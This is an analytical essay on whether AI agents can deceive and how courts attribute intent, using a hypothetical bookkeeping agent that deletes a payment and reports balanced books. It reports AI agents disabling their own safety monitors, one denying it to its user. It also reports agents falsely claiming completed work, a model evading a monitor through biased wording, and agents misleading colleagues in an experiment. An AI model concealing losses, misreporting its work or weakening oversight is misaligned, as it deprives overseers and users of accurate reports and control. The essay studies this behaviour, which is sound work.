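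### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, software acted for both the buyer and the seller. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it using a program that Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had designed almost alone. The program set its prices from other orders on the exchange and would have stopped if there were too few. To keep it running, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit for selling ether, another cryptocurrency.

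In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that generated most of the exchange's orders, so the program stopped generating them. The exchange's software then calculated that two traders might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. This was Boonen's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

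Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. A court can release someone from a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake, but no person on either side knew that these trades were happening. The majority, led by Chief Justice Menon, held that when deterministic programs make a contract, the programmer's knowledge is what counts. A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input, and the judges reasoned that it can do only what its programmer told it to do. They therefore asked whether Boonen, when he set the price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from that.

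The trial judge had found that he was not. Boonen chose the price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had not thought in any detail about who might accept it. When he saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought this an unlikely thing for a man to do if he had designed his program to exploit a breakdown. (Quoine's common-law defence would have failed in any case, because the majority held that the traders were mistaken about how the exchange worked and not about any term of the contract.)

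Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the email showed instead that Boonen recognised an obvious error as soon as he saw it. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances, and would have let Quoine undo the trades. Quoine had made a similar argument, and the majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a person checking each deal, so the court should not invent a check for them afterwards.

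Lord Mance's test works for any kind of software because it does not depend on what a programmer foresaw. A reasonable accountant who had seen the bank statement would realise at once that the agent's report was misleading, which would be a good reason to make the accountancy firm correct it. But Lord Mance was deciding whether B2C2 could keep a windfall, and he did not need to find that anyone had meant to cheat. His test would not show that anyone meant to deceive the owner.

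The majority's test fails for a different reason. The programmer's mind is worth examining only if the programmer decided what the program would do. Boonen had chosen the number 10, so it made sense to ask him why, but nobody chose the deletion. The court emphasized determinism, which is not quite the important difference. Engineers can set up a language model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same input, and still not know the answer until they run it.

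The judges knew their rule had limits. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) observed that the case might have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits.

One part of the majority's rule does carry over to AI agents. The court said that knowledge acquired after the programming also counts, so an operator who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it cannot plead ignorance. Suppose the accountancy firm learns in March that its agent deletes payments that don't match, and keeps using it because clients like tidy reports. From then on, the firm has an ordinary human intention to conceal, like the manager who leaves automatic deletion running on his own mailbox.

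### Intent in the design of a program

A program's design can also show what its user wanted. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) concerned spoofing, which Congress made a crime in 2010. A spoofer places an order intending to cancel it before anyone can accept, so that other traders see demand or supply that isn't real. The spoofer makes no false statement in words, but the same court held in *United States v. Smith* that spoofing is fraud, as Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports.

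Michael Coscia traded futures, contracts to buy or sell a commodity at a set price on a later date. In one round of copper trading, his program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. It then placed much larger orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The apparent demand pushed the price up, and Coscia sold his five contracts. The program then placed large orders to sell, which pushed the price back down. It bought back five contracts at 32750 and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks, tens of thousands of such rounds earned him $1.4 million.

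Lawful traders often cancel orders, so the prosecution had to prove that Coscia intended to cancel his when he placed them. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains that a lawful trader cancels because of something that happens after the order is placed, while a spoofer never wants anyone to accept it. Coscia's program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when his small order had gone through, or as soon as anybody accepted part of a large one. The court held that these settings "clearly indicate an intent to cancel" (quoted by LexBlog). When investigators asked Coscia why only the large orders had these settings, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." Jeremiah Park, who designed the program, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like "a decoy".

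The prosecution also had the kind of figures that jurors in a bookkeeper's trial would have to guess. On a second exchange where Coscia used his programs, other traders accepted about 52% of his small orders and 0.5% of his large ones. The exchange's compliance director testified that traders normally place orders of roughly the same size and cancel them at the same rate. An innocent explanation therefore had to account for a pattern the director had not seen in anyone else's trading. The jury convicted Coscia, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld both.

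Park designed the program, but the court considered what Coscia wanted it to do. In *Quoine*, the programmer's state of mind mattered because the programmer, Boonen, also used the software to trade. When the programmer and the user are different people, the programmer may be only a witness.

The firm's written instructions to the bookkeeping agent are the closest equivalent to Coscia's settings. If the firm told the agent to remove any payment that might make a client ask questions, that would be strong evidence of the firm's intent. More probably, the firm told it to make sure the ledger reconciles before the end of the month. Every honest client wants that too, so the instruction is little evidence of whether the firm wanted losses hidden.

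### A machine as the victim

Attribution is also a problem when a person lies to a machine. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) describes how SKAT, the Danish tax authority, lost a £1.4 billion fraud claim in an English court, *SKAT v Solo Capital*. Between 2012 and 2015, SKAT paid 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds. The claims came from "cum-ex" trading, in which investors sell shares just before a dividend and deliver them just after. This obscures who owned the shares on the dividend date, so two investors can each claim a refund of a tax that only one paid.

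A victim of fraudulent misrepresentation must have relied on the false statement. The SKAT employee who processed the claims did not analyse their contents, so no human had relied on them. English law accepts that a computer system can by itself rely on a statement, which lawyers call systemic reliance, but the claimant has to show that the system was built to work that way. SKAT offered no such evidence. Its system paid anyone who submitted a complete form, and the court called its controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". In the court's view, fraudsters had exploited the system without deceiving it or anyone at SKAT. The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

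Suppose the supplier noticed that the agent pays whatever arrives and deliberately sent the $4,000 invoice again under a new number. If the firm's engineers had built the agent to pay only for goods that the supplier says he has delivered, the firm could argue that its system relied on his false statement. If the agent paid anything that looked like an invoice, the supplier could answer that he had exploited a weakness without deceiving anyone. That defence is unattractive, but *SKAT* supports it. Dechert warns that companies that cannot explain how their systems work will find reliance hard to prove, and few companies can explain why a language model paid a particular invoice.

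Systemic reliance allows a court to find that a machine relied on a statement without finding that it believed anything. The court looks for reliance in what the designers planned, and designers often plan for a system to act on the information it receives. This approach is less useful for intent, because designers rarely plan for a system to hide things from its users, and when they do, their own intent is enough to make them liable.

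### Google's own words

A German court has gone further than the others in treating a machine's output as a company's. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May against Google over the AI summaries above its search results. A publishing house and its subsidiary complained about a search, suggested by Google's autocomplete, that combined a company name with the German word for "scam". The summary linked the publishers to fraud and included claims that they lured customers into subscription traps and often changed names to avoid being traced. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the system had confused them with other, disreputable companies.

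Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information and was responsible only once somebody had alerted it to an obvious violation. LG München I held that the summaries were Google's own content and that Google was directly liable for them. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasons: the summaries used their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would have left the victims with no legal remedy. The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

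This was an interim injunction, and in June Google was preparing to appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the question as still under debate in Germany, but Oxford Law Blogs (2026) lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that point the same way under different statutes. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission".

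On this reasoning, "The books balance" is the accountancy firm's own statement, even though no employee wrote it, and the firm cannot blame the agent. That would be enough for a legal claim that requires only a false or misleading statement, but not for fraud, which also requires a particular state of mind. The Munich publishers wanted to stop false claims about themselves, and they did not have to prove that anyone at Google knew the claims were false. The court attributed the words to Google without attributing a state of mind to it.

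Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He points out that if a company hired human writers to produce its summaries, it would be liable for their inaccuracies. The comparison is persuasive for inaccuracies but not for lies, because a company's liability for a writer's lie depends on the writer's intent. When software produces the same sentence, there may be no intent on which to base the company's liability.

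### When nobody knew

Suppose everyone behaved reasonably. The developer tested the agent on thousands of ledgers and never saw it hide a payment. The accountancy firm told the agent to keep accurate books. The partner read the report and believed it, and nobody opened the log. The owner still has a misleading report and a loss of $4,000 that he doesn't know about.

No rule of attribution establishes intent here. No employee committed a fraud that could count as the firm's. Combining the employees' knowledge doesn't help, because none of them knew about the deletion. The First Circuit counted what employees knew, not what was in an unread file. Posner's inference about General Motors doesn't help either, since a partner can easily be unaware of one supplier's invoice. The developer did not foresee the deletion, and the firm's instructions suggest that the firm wanted the opposite.

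An article on Mondaq gives two more examples. A struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise its receipts without breaking the law, and after some months the agent starts using false billing codes that inflate what the government pays. A trading firm's agent learns from a copy of the federal statutes that predates the ban on spoofing, and begins to spoof. The trading agent could leave the same record of orders as Coscia's program, but nobody could testify, as Jeremiah Park did, that someone had asked for a decoy. The article concludes that the people in both examples were at worst negligent, which is not enough for these crimes. The companies would probably escape liability too, because corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a federal appeals court quoted in the article.

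The "flagrant indifference" test from *Bank of New England* comes closest to filling the gap. If three clients had complained about missing payments and the firm had never checked the logs, a jury might well find flagrant indifference. But the firm would be at fault for ignoring complaints, and the verdict would be the same whether the agent was hiding payments or tidying a ledger. A firm that had received no complaints would not be liable on this basis.

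The owner might still recover his $4,000. He could sue for breach of contract if the firm promised accurate books, or for negligence if a reasonable firm would have checked the log. Neither claim requires that anyone meant to mislead him. But he loses the fraud claim, and the state loses its prosecution. A firm that replaced a dishonest bookkeeper with an agent that made the same deletions would therefore reduce its legal risk without making its clients safer. Some legal scholars would respond by judging the use of AI agents by objective standards.

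### Why a company is a poor model for software

Some judges expect company law to solve the problem. In a 2018 patent case that Kingsley Napley quotes, Lord Briggs remarked that courts are used to identifying the governing mind of a corporation and will no doubt manage to do the same for robots. The comparison is natural because neither a company nor an AI agent has a mind in the way that a bookkeeper does, and courts have long attributed knowledge to companies.

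However, a court looking for a company's governing mind is looking for a person. Every piece of the Bank of New England's collective knowledge belonged to an employee, and the prosecution could call a teller to testify about what she and her superior had known. Posner could infer that somebody at Tellabs was lying because he knew what senior managers normally find out about their main products. An AI agent, by contrast, consists of a model's numerical parameters, some instructions and a few tools, none of which is itself a mind that a lawyer could question.

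A defender of the comparison could reply that collective knowledge is already a fiction. If three employees each know a third of a rule, the court treats the bank as knowing the whole rule, even though nobody there does. By the same reasoning, an agent could be said to know about a payment recorded in its files. One answer is that the court's fiction only combines knowledge that people really had. The three employees each knew their part, and the bank could have arranged for them to talk to each other, so it seems fair to treat the bank as if they had.

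The accountancy firm could likewise have arranged for somebody to read the agent's log, and a court could reasonably treat the firm as knowing what that person would have found. Such a rule about supervision would establish what the firm should have known about the deletion, but not that anyone made the deletion to hide a payment. Attribution can transfer an intention only if somebody had it, so if none of the people intended to hide the payment, the only candidate left is the agent.

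## What could it mean for a system without settled mental states to deceive?

If no person meant to hide the second $4,000 payment, the agent itself may still have deceived the owner. Whether it did depends on what deceiving requires, and the main accounts differ. Philosophers have traditionally required an intention to cause a false belief. Biologists study animals that cannot explain themselves, so they ask who benefits when a signal misleads. Some computer scientists keep the word "intention" but define it by how a system would behave in different circumstances.

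### Intending a false belief

Many philosophers find the dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", too broad. On the traditional definition, deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi has not deceived Paul on the traditional definition, because she did not intend him to have this false belief. Philosophers who accept that definition can still say that she misled him, since they use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without an intention.

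Deceiving also differs from lying, which requires stating something one believes to be untrue. A person can deceive with a true statement, by staying silent, or by packing a bag so that a thief thinks she is going on holiday. The agent could therefore have deceived someone even if the books really did balance. Deceiving also has to succeed, so a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone.

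Philosophers have adjusted the traditional definition to cover harder cases, and several of these adjustments make it fit the agent better. The agent may not have given the owner a new belief, since he probably assumed all along that the company had paid the invoice only once. But Thomas Carson's definition also covers causing someone to persist in a false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan ask whether the person would have given up the belief if the deceiver had not acted, and the owner might well have given it up if he had seen the second entry.

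On another of Carson's definitions, a deceiver need not believe the claim is false, but she must not believe it is true. If Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in, convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. An agent that reported balanced books without any view about where the money had gone could be in Michael's position. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has proposed that a deceiver must also work by producing evidence. This condition excludes implanting a belief by brain surgery but not editing a ledger, since the edited ledger is evidence.

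If the owner had instead never thought about the supplier, the deletion would have kept him ignorant without giving him a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan call this negative deception, and they would include hiding part of a newspaper so that someone doesn't learn of an earthquake. Mahon answers that ignorance is different from error, and that keeping people ignorant is not deceiving them. His distinction separates concealment from deception. The deletion hides a payment, and the report that the books balance can then give the owner the false belief that nothing is wrong.

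The agent therefore meets every condition of the traditional definition except intention, which nobody can establish. It misled the owner, but may or may not have deceived him. Chisholm and Feehan would avoid this difficulty because they think deception can be unintentional. On their broadest definition, the agent did deceive the owner, but Steffi also deceived Paul, and a bookkeeper who mistakes a real payment for a duplicate would count as a deceiver too. A definition that covers all three cases doesn't help much in deciding whom to blame.

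### Misleading to the sender's benefit

A stick insect looks like a twig, and a bird that might have eaten it flies on. The insect did not plan this, so calling its camouflage deceptive requires an account of deception that does not depend on intention. In the account from the study of animal signals, a signal deceives when the receiver wrongly takes it to show that some condition holds, and acts on that mistake in a way that benefits the sender. Here the signal is the insect's shape, which the bird wrongly takes to show that the insect is a twig.

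Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, adapt this account to AI systems. They classify a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
3. That belief differs from the sender's own belief.

Chen and colleagues want to avoid assuming that the sender has intentions, but their conditions for deception still refer to the sender's belief, which is just as hard to establish for an AI agent. The conditions also cover some cases where nobody ends up with a false belief. In a Sartre story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prisoner named Ibbieta tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there, and the guards release Ibbieta. On the traditional account,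 he lied to the guards but did not deceive them about where the comrade was. Under Chen and colleagues' conditions, he did deceive them, because they believed something that he did not.

The stick insect is a borderline case for the adapted version. The insect benefits, and the bird responds sensibly to what it sees, but the insect presumably has no belief about whether it is a twig. The insect therefore deceives the bird only if having no belief counts as having a different one.

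A broken fuel gauge is an easier case. If the needle sticks at half full, the driver may pass the last petrol station and run out of fuel. The gauge has misled her but does not benefit, so on either version it has not deceived her. If a dealer jammed the needle to sell the car, the dealer benefits and is the deceiver. Without the requirement of a benefit, any faulty instrument that misled someone would count as deceptive.

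That requirement doesn't exclude people who make honest mistakes that happen to benefit them. Suppose a bookkeeper adds up a client's bill wrongly, and the client pays $400 too much. She has misled the client to her own benefit, so under the biological account, taken literally, she is a deceiver. Under the adapted version she isn't, because she and the client believe the same wrong total. But that version relies on what she believed, so it doesn't help with the agent.

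Chen and colleagues also suggest a way to recognise deception without relying on the sender's beliefs. They look for a false signal that becomes more likely as the gain from it grows, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does. Honest arithmetic errors don't meet this test over time, because a careless bookkeeper should undercharge about as often as she overcharges.

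A thought experiment in Shkolnikov (2026), *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows why it matters whether a system hides something because it gains by doing so. A system tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deception. But the coins are independent, so the advantage of hiding a trade doesn't affect whether the system hides one. Weighting the coins to make this combination more frequent would not make it any more deceptive.

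Shkolnikov proposes comparing a system's advantageous falsehoods with its other falsehoods. For the bookkeeping agent, this would mean comparing how often it hides real losses with how often it reports losses that never happened. An agent that makes both errors equally often is merely unreliable. If it nearly always errs by hiding losses, the effect on the owner may be part of why it does so.

A single deletion cannot reveal such a pattern. It is also unclear what the agent would gain. An insect benefits by surviving, but the agent keeps none of the $4,000. Chen and colleagues accept indirect gains, such as continued use and good evaluations, though here the accountancy firm is the one keeping a client. Perhaps the agent's training rewarded reports like this one. That would explain where the habit came from, much as the survival of earlier insects explains the shape of their descendants,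 but it would not show that the agent gains anything from misleading this owner. The functional account supports a charge of deception against the agent only if someone first decides that a past training reward, or the firm's profit, is the agent's benefit.

### Would the agent have done it anyway?

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) keeps intention in the definition of deception, but defines both intention and belief through behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates the definitions. They concern a sender S, a target T and a proposition φ, a claim that can be true or false.

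An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. Write d for what the agent does, d(φ) for what it would do after observing that φ is true, and d(not-φ) for what it would do after observing that φ is false. The agent believes φ when:

d = d(φ) and d(φ) ≠ d(not-φ)

Someone believes that it is raining if she takes an umbrella, as she would if she had seen rain, but would leave it at home if she had seen that it was dry. If she takes an umbrella every day, we can't tell from that whether she believes it is raining.

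*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed, some alternative would be at least as good for the agent as what it did. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were guaranteed. But he would still start it if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

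The mathematical version compares policies, which are rules for choosing what to do in each situation. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and EU a policy's expected utility, meaning how good its results are for the agent on average. The agent intends the outcome Y if, for some alternative:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

Y must also contain nothing unnecessary. Otherwise the insurance money and the burnt car would pass the test as a pair, and Bob would count as intending both. Bob knew the car would burn, so under the Model Penal Code he destroyed it knowingly but not purposely, and the test identifies only purpose.

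With these definitions, S deceives T about φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes φ, and φ is false.
- S does not believe φ.

In symbols, this is I(S, D) ∧ B(T, φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬B(S, φ), where D is T's decision, I means "intentionally causes", B means "believes", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply the definition to a simple war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller scores 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Its best policy is always to defend, while the target attacks only when it sees a retreat.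 The signaller's average scores are:

Always defend: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9

Retreat when weak: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

Retreat when weak, if the target were certain not to attack: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0

Honesty scores less than bluffing in the game (2.8 against 2.9), but without the danger of attack honesty would score more (3.0). The signaller therefore bluffs to prevent an attack, and it intends the target's decision not to attack. When the signaller is weak, the target holds back, as it would if it had observed a strong opponent. It would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

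The signaller does not believe this, because it defends whether it is strong or weak and so, on this definition of belief, has no identifiable belief about its own strength. The definition of deception requires only that the sender not believe φ, rather than that it believe φ is false. This is also why the definition can cover the case of Michael and the bridge.

For the bookkeeping agent, let φ be "the company paid the invoice once", and let the owner's decision be to accept the report without asking questions. The owner believes φ, which is false. The agent does not believe φ if it would have deleted the same entry and written the same report whatever the bank statement showed. A human bookkeeper who took the second entry for a duplicate does believe φ, because she would have reported the loss if she had seen both payments on the statement. The definition therefore correctly concludes that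 she did not deceive the owner.

The agent's case then depends on whether it intended the owner to accept the report. Imagine two agents that each lose 1 point for deleting an entry. One of them, the hider, gains 10 points if the owner accepts the report, which he will do only if he sees no second payment. The hider scores 9 if it deletes the entry recording that payment and 0 if it leaves it. If the owner were certain to accept the report anyway, the hider would score 10 by leaving the entry, so it deletes the entry to secure his acceptance.

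The tidier gains 10 points if the ledger contains one payment for each invoice. It also scores 9 by deleting the entry and 0 by leaving it. Guaranteeing the owner's acceptance would not change its choice, because leaving the entry would still score 0. By this definition, the hider deceives the owner and the tidier does not, although both leave the same log.

Nobody knows what a real agent's points would be, or whether it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version of the test that needs only behaviour. If Γ(M) is the policy a system follows in situation M, the system intended Y when:

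Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed)

The accountancy firm could give the agent the same ledger again and tell it that the owner has already approved the accounts. If the agent then left the second entry alone, this would be evidence that it had deleted the entry to get his approval. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original one for a system that makes the best choice in every circumstance and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit that description.

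Fixing one fact can also change others. GPT-4, now an old model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when Ward and colleagues asked it to. It refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the model may not have identified the instructions until the user named the explosive. Likewise, telling the bookkeeping agent that the owner has approved the accounts might suggest to it that the entries are correct.

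Even a clear result would not show that the aim came from the agent. Shkolnikov compares a model to someone who reads out a misleading script. The reader may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. If the firm's instructions supplied the aim of hiding losses from clients, the agent could pass the test, but it would still be more natural to blame the firm.

The stick insect and the fuel gauge both fail the behavioural test. The insect would look the same even if the bird were certain to ignore it, and the stuck needle would not move even if the driver were certain to drive on. The test concerns what the finished agent would do, even though different rewards might have produced a different agent, just as natural selection might have produced a different insect in a world without birds. A habit left over from training therefore counts as an intention only if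 the agent would drop it when it no longer served a purpose.

### Treating a system as if it had beliefs

A critic could object that these definitions describe only behaviour, which should not be called "belief" or "intention". One defence is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can do this without first settling what a mind is or whether the system is conscious. Smith and colleagues take this approach when they credit a system with whatever beliefs help to predict its behaviour.

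They describe the stance as a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing two often lets an observer predict the third. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is more likely to be acting from habit.

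Observers can interpret animals this way because they have a good idea of what animals want. A language model's beliefs and desires are both in doubt, so observers have only its actions to go on. In a conversation without tools, its only actions are its words. An agent with tools gives observers more evidence, because what it does to a ledger, for example, can contradict what it reports.

The main objection to the stance is that it makes attribution too easy. A thermostat acts as though it believes the room is cold and wants it to be warm. It also passes the behavioural test for intention, because it would leave the heating off if the room were certain to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues concede that their test covers "a very broad range of systems". Some philosophers would set a higher standard, under which a system believes something only if an internal structure, such as a sentence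 in a language of thought, represents it.

A defender of the stance can reply that an attribution has to improve predictions. Anyone who knows the temperature at which the thermostat switches on can already predict what it will do, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. But someone playing against a chess program cannot trace its code during the game, and can predict many of the program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Ward and colleagues similarly say that the better the model of a rational agent fits a system, the more appropriate it is to say that the system has intentions.

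The reply is good, but it makes attribution a matter of degree and requires evidence about each system. Saying that the bookkeeping agent wants to hide losses is useful only if it predicts behavior that "it deletes whatever doesn't match" does not. For example, it might predict that the agent would also alter the payment log, or leave an unmatched entry alone when the owner already knew about it.

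### Verdicts on the bookkeeping agent

| Account | What deceiving requires | Did the agent deceive the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false | Undetermined. It misled him, but nobody can establish an intention. |
| Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition | Causing or allowing a false belief or ignorance, intentionally or not | Yes, but an honest mistake would count too. |
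| Functional, from animal signals | Misleading a receiver to the sender's benefit | Only if a past training reward or the firm's profit counts as the agent's benefit. |
| Functional, as adapted in *AI Deception* | A gain for the sender from the receiver's rational response to a belief that differs from the sender's | Undetermined. The agent's belief and its benefit are both unclear, and one deletion cannot show a pattern. |
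| Formal, from Ward and his co-authors | Intentionally causing the target's decision, where the target has a false belief that the sender does not share | Yes, if it did not itself believe there was one payment and deleted the entry to secure the owner's acceptance. No, if it would have deleted the entry anyway. |

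## Can intent to conceal be inferred from what an AI system does?

Under most accounts of deception, we can't say whether the bookkeeping agent deceived anyone until we know what it was aiming at. A court would try to infer the agent's aim from its conduct, as courts do with people. That inference assumes that people engage in the conduct in question more often when they have something to hide, that they know what they are hiding, that their goals are fairly stable, and that the court can rule out innocent explanations. Each assumption is weaker for an AI agent, although experiments can partly compensate.

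In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One silenced security alerts because of an earlier, unrelated instruction not to send messages. The other removed a monitor and told the user it had not. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation". *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

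An employer would probably dismiss a security guard immediately for switching off a camera and denying it. OpenAI built these agents and can rerun them, but could not explain their denial.

### How often would an agent delete the entry anyway?

In the earlier calculation, a human bookkeeper with nothing to hide had a 0.05 chance of deleting the entry. Jurors know people well enough to supply a figure like that, but they don't know AI agents, and the true figure could be much higher. Suppose it is 0.4, and leave the other numbers alone:

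Probability of hiding, given the deletion = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.27

Of 100 agents in this position, 20 are hiding the loss, and 12 of those delete the entry. Of the 80 that are hiding nothing, 32 also delete it. So 12 of the 44 agents that delete the entry are hiding the loss. The owner therefore learns very little from the deletion, which raises the probability that the agent is hiding the loss from 0.2 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 when a person deleted the entry.

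The 0.4 is invented, like the 0.05, but there are reasons to expect a high figure. Monthly reports usually end by saying that the books balance, so an agent may write that sentence merely in imitation. A model may also produce a lie because the situation reads like a story with a liar in it, much as a novelist writes a character's lies. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, in which it was a secret service agent and the US president asked about a possible breach. The model assured him that everything was secure and described its own ramrod posture and steady voice. The researchers doubt that it was trying to fool anyone.

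Researchers sometimes count an agent's mistakes as trickery. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises a study of models playing chess against a strong program. That study's definition of hacking included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. Similarly, an agent that deletes a real payment because it misread a bank statement has made a mistake that could look like concealment.

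Training can reward a habit that happens to hide information. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications from data that favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which passed the monitor and still influenced the decision. The model may have planned this to get round the monitor, or it may equally have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some applicants, without representing why this was rewarded. The bookkeeping agent's deletion could be a similar reflex.

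Another explanation is persistence, which OpenAI favoured for its own agents. OpenAI had already warned in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that models that work on a hard problem for a long time get more chances to take unwanted actions. It had paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. A bookkeeper who can't close the month because two entries conflict will eventually ask someone, but a persistent agent may keep trying things until the error message disappears, and deleting an entry can make it disappear.

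All of these causes could leave the same log as an attempt to hide the loss. They also weaken the supporting evidence. In the human case, a false claim to have checked the bank statement was four times as likely from someone hiding a loss. Applied to the agent, that ratio would raise the probability of concealment from 0.27 to 0.6. But agents claim to have done work they haven't done in many kinds of tasks, as Guo and colleagues found when they sabotaged their agents' tools. If the false claim is only 1.2 times as likely from an agent that is hiding something, the probability rises to 0.31.

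The starting figure of 0.2 is no more reliable. Jurors have some idea how many bookkeepers would cover up a loss, but nobody has a comparable idea about AI agents. If the right figure were 0.02, the probability after taking the deletion into account would be about 0.03.

### Agents with something to hide

Researchers can replace invented figures with real ones by giving agents a secret and observing what they do. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which four employees let their personal AI agents divide up two tasks. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have each told a colleague in private messages that they will not work with Bob, who has a history of harassment and sexist comments. Bob has to do the first task, and either Alice or Carol has to join him. Their agents can read the private messages but have instructions not to reveal or hint at anything in them.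 The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking what the actual obstacle is.

An agent in this position can't be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the other task all at once. It can refuse to explain itself, give way, reveal the secret or mislead the others, but nobody tells it to mislead them.

The main experiment covered 140 agents running on seven open-weight models. Of these, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of the 135 misled the others. Of those 107, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the second task when she had written that she wasn't. The other 66 said only true things but presented a substitute reason, such as a wish to learn something new, as the real one. The experimenters call these two behaviors "false claim" and "misdirection" and count both as deception. Most of the 28 agents that tried to keep their employee away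 from Bob without misleading the others declined to explain.

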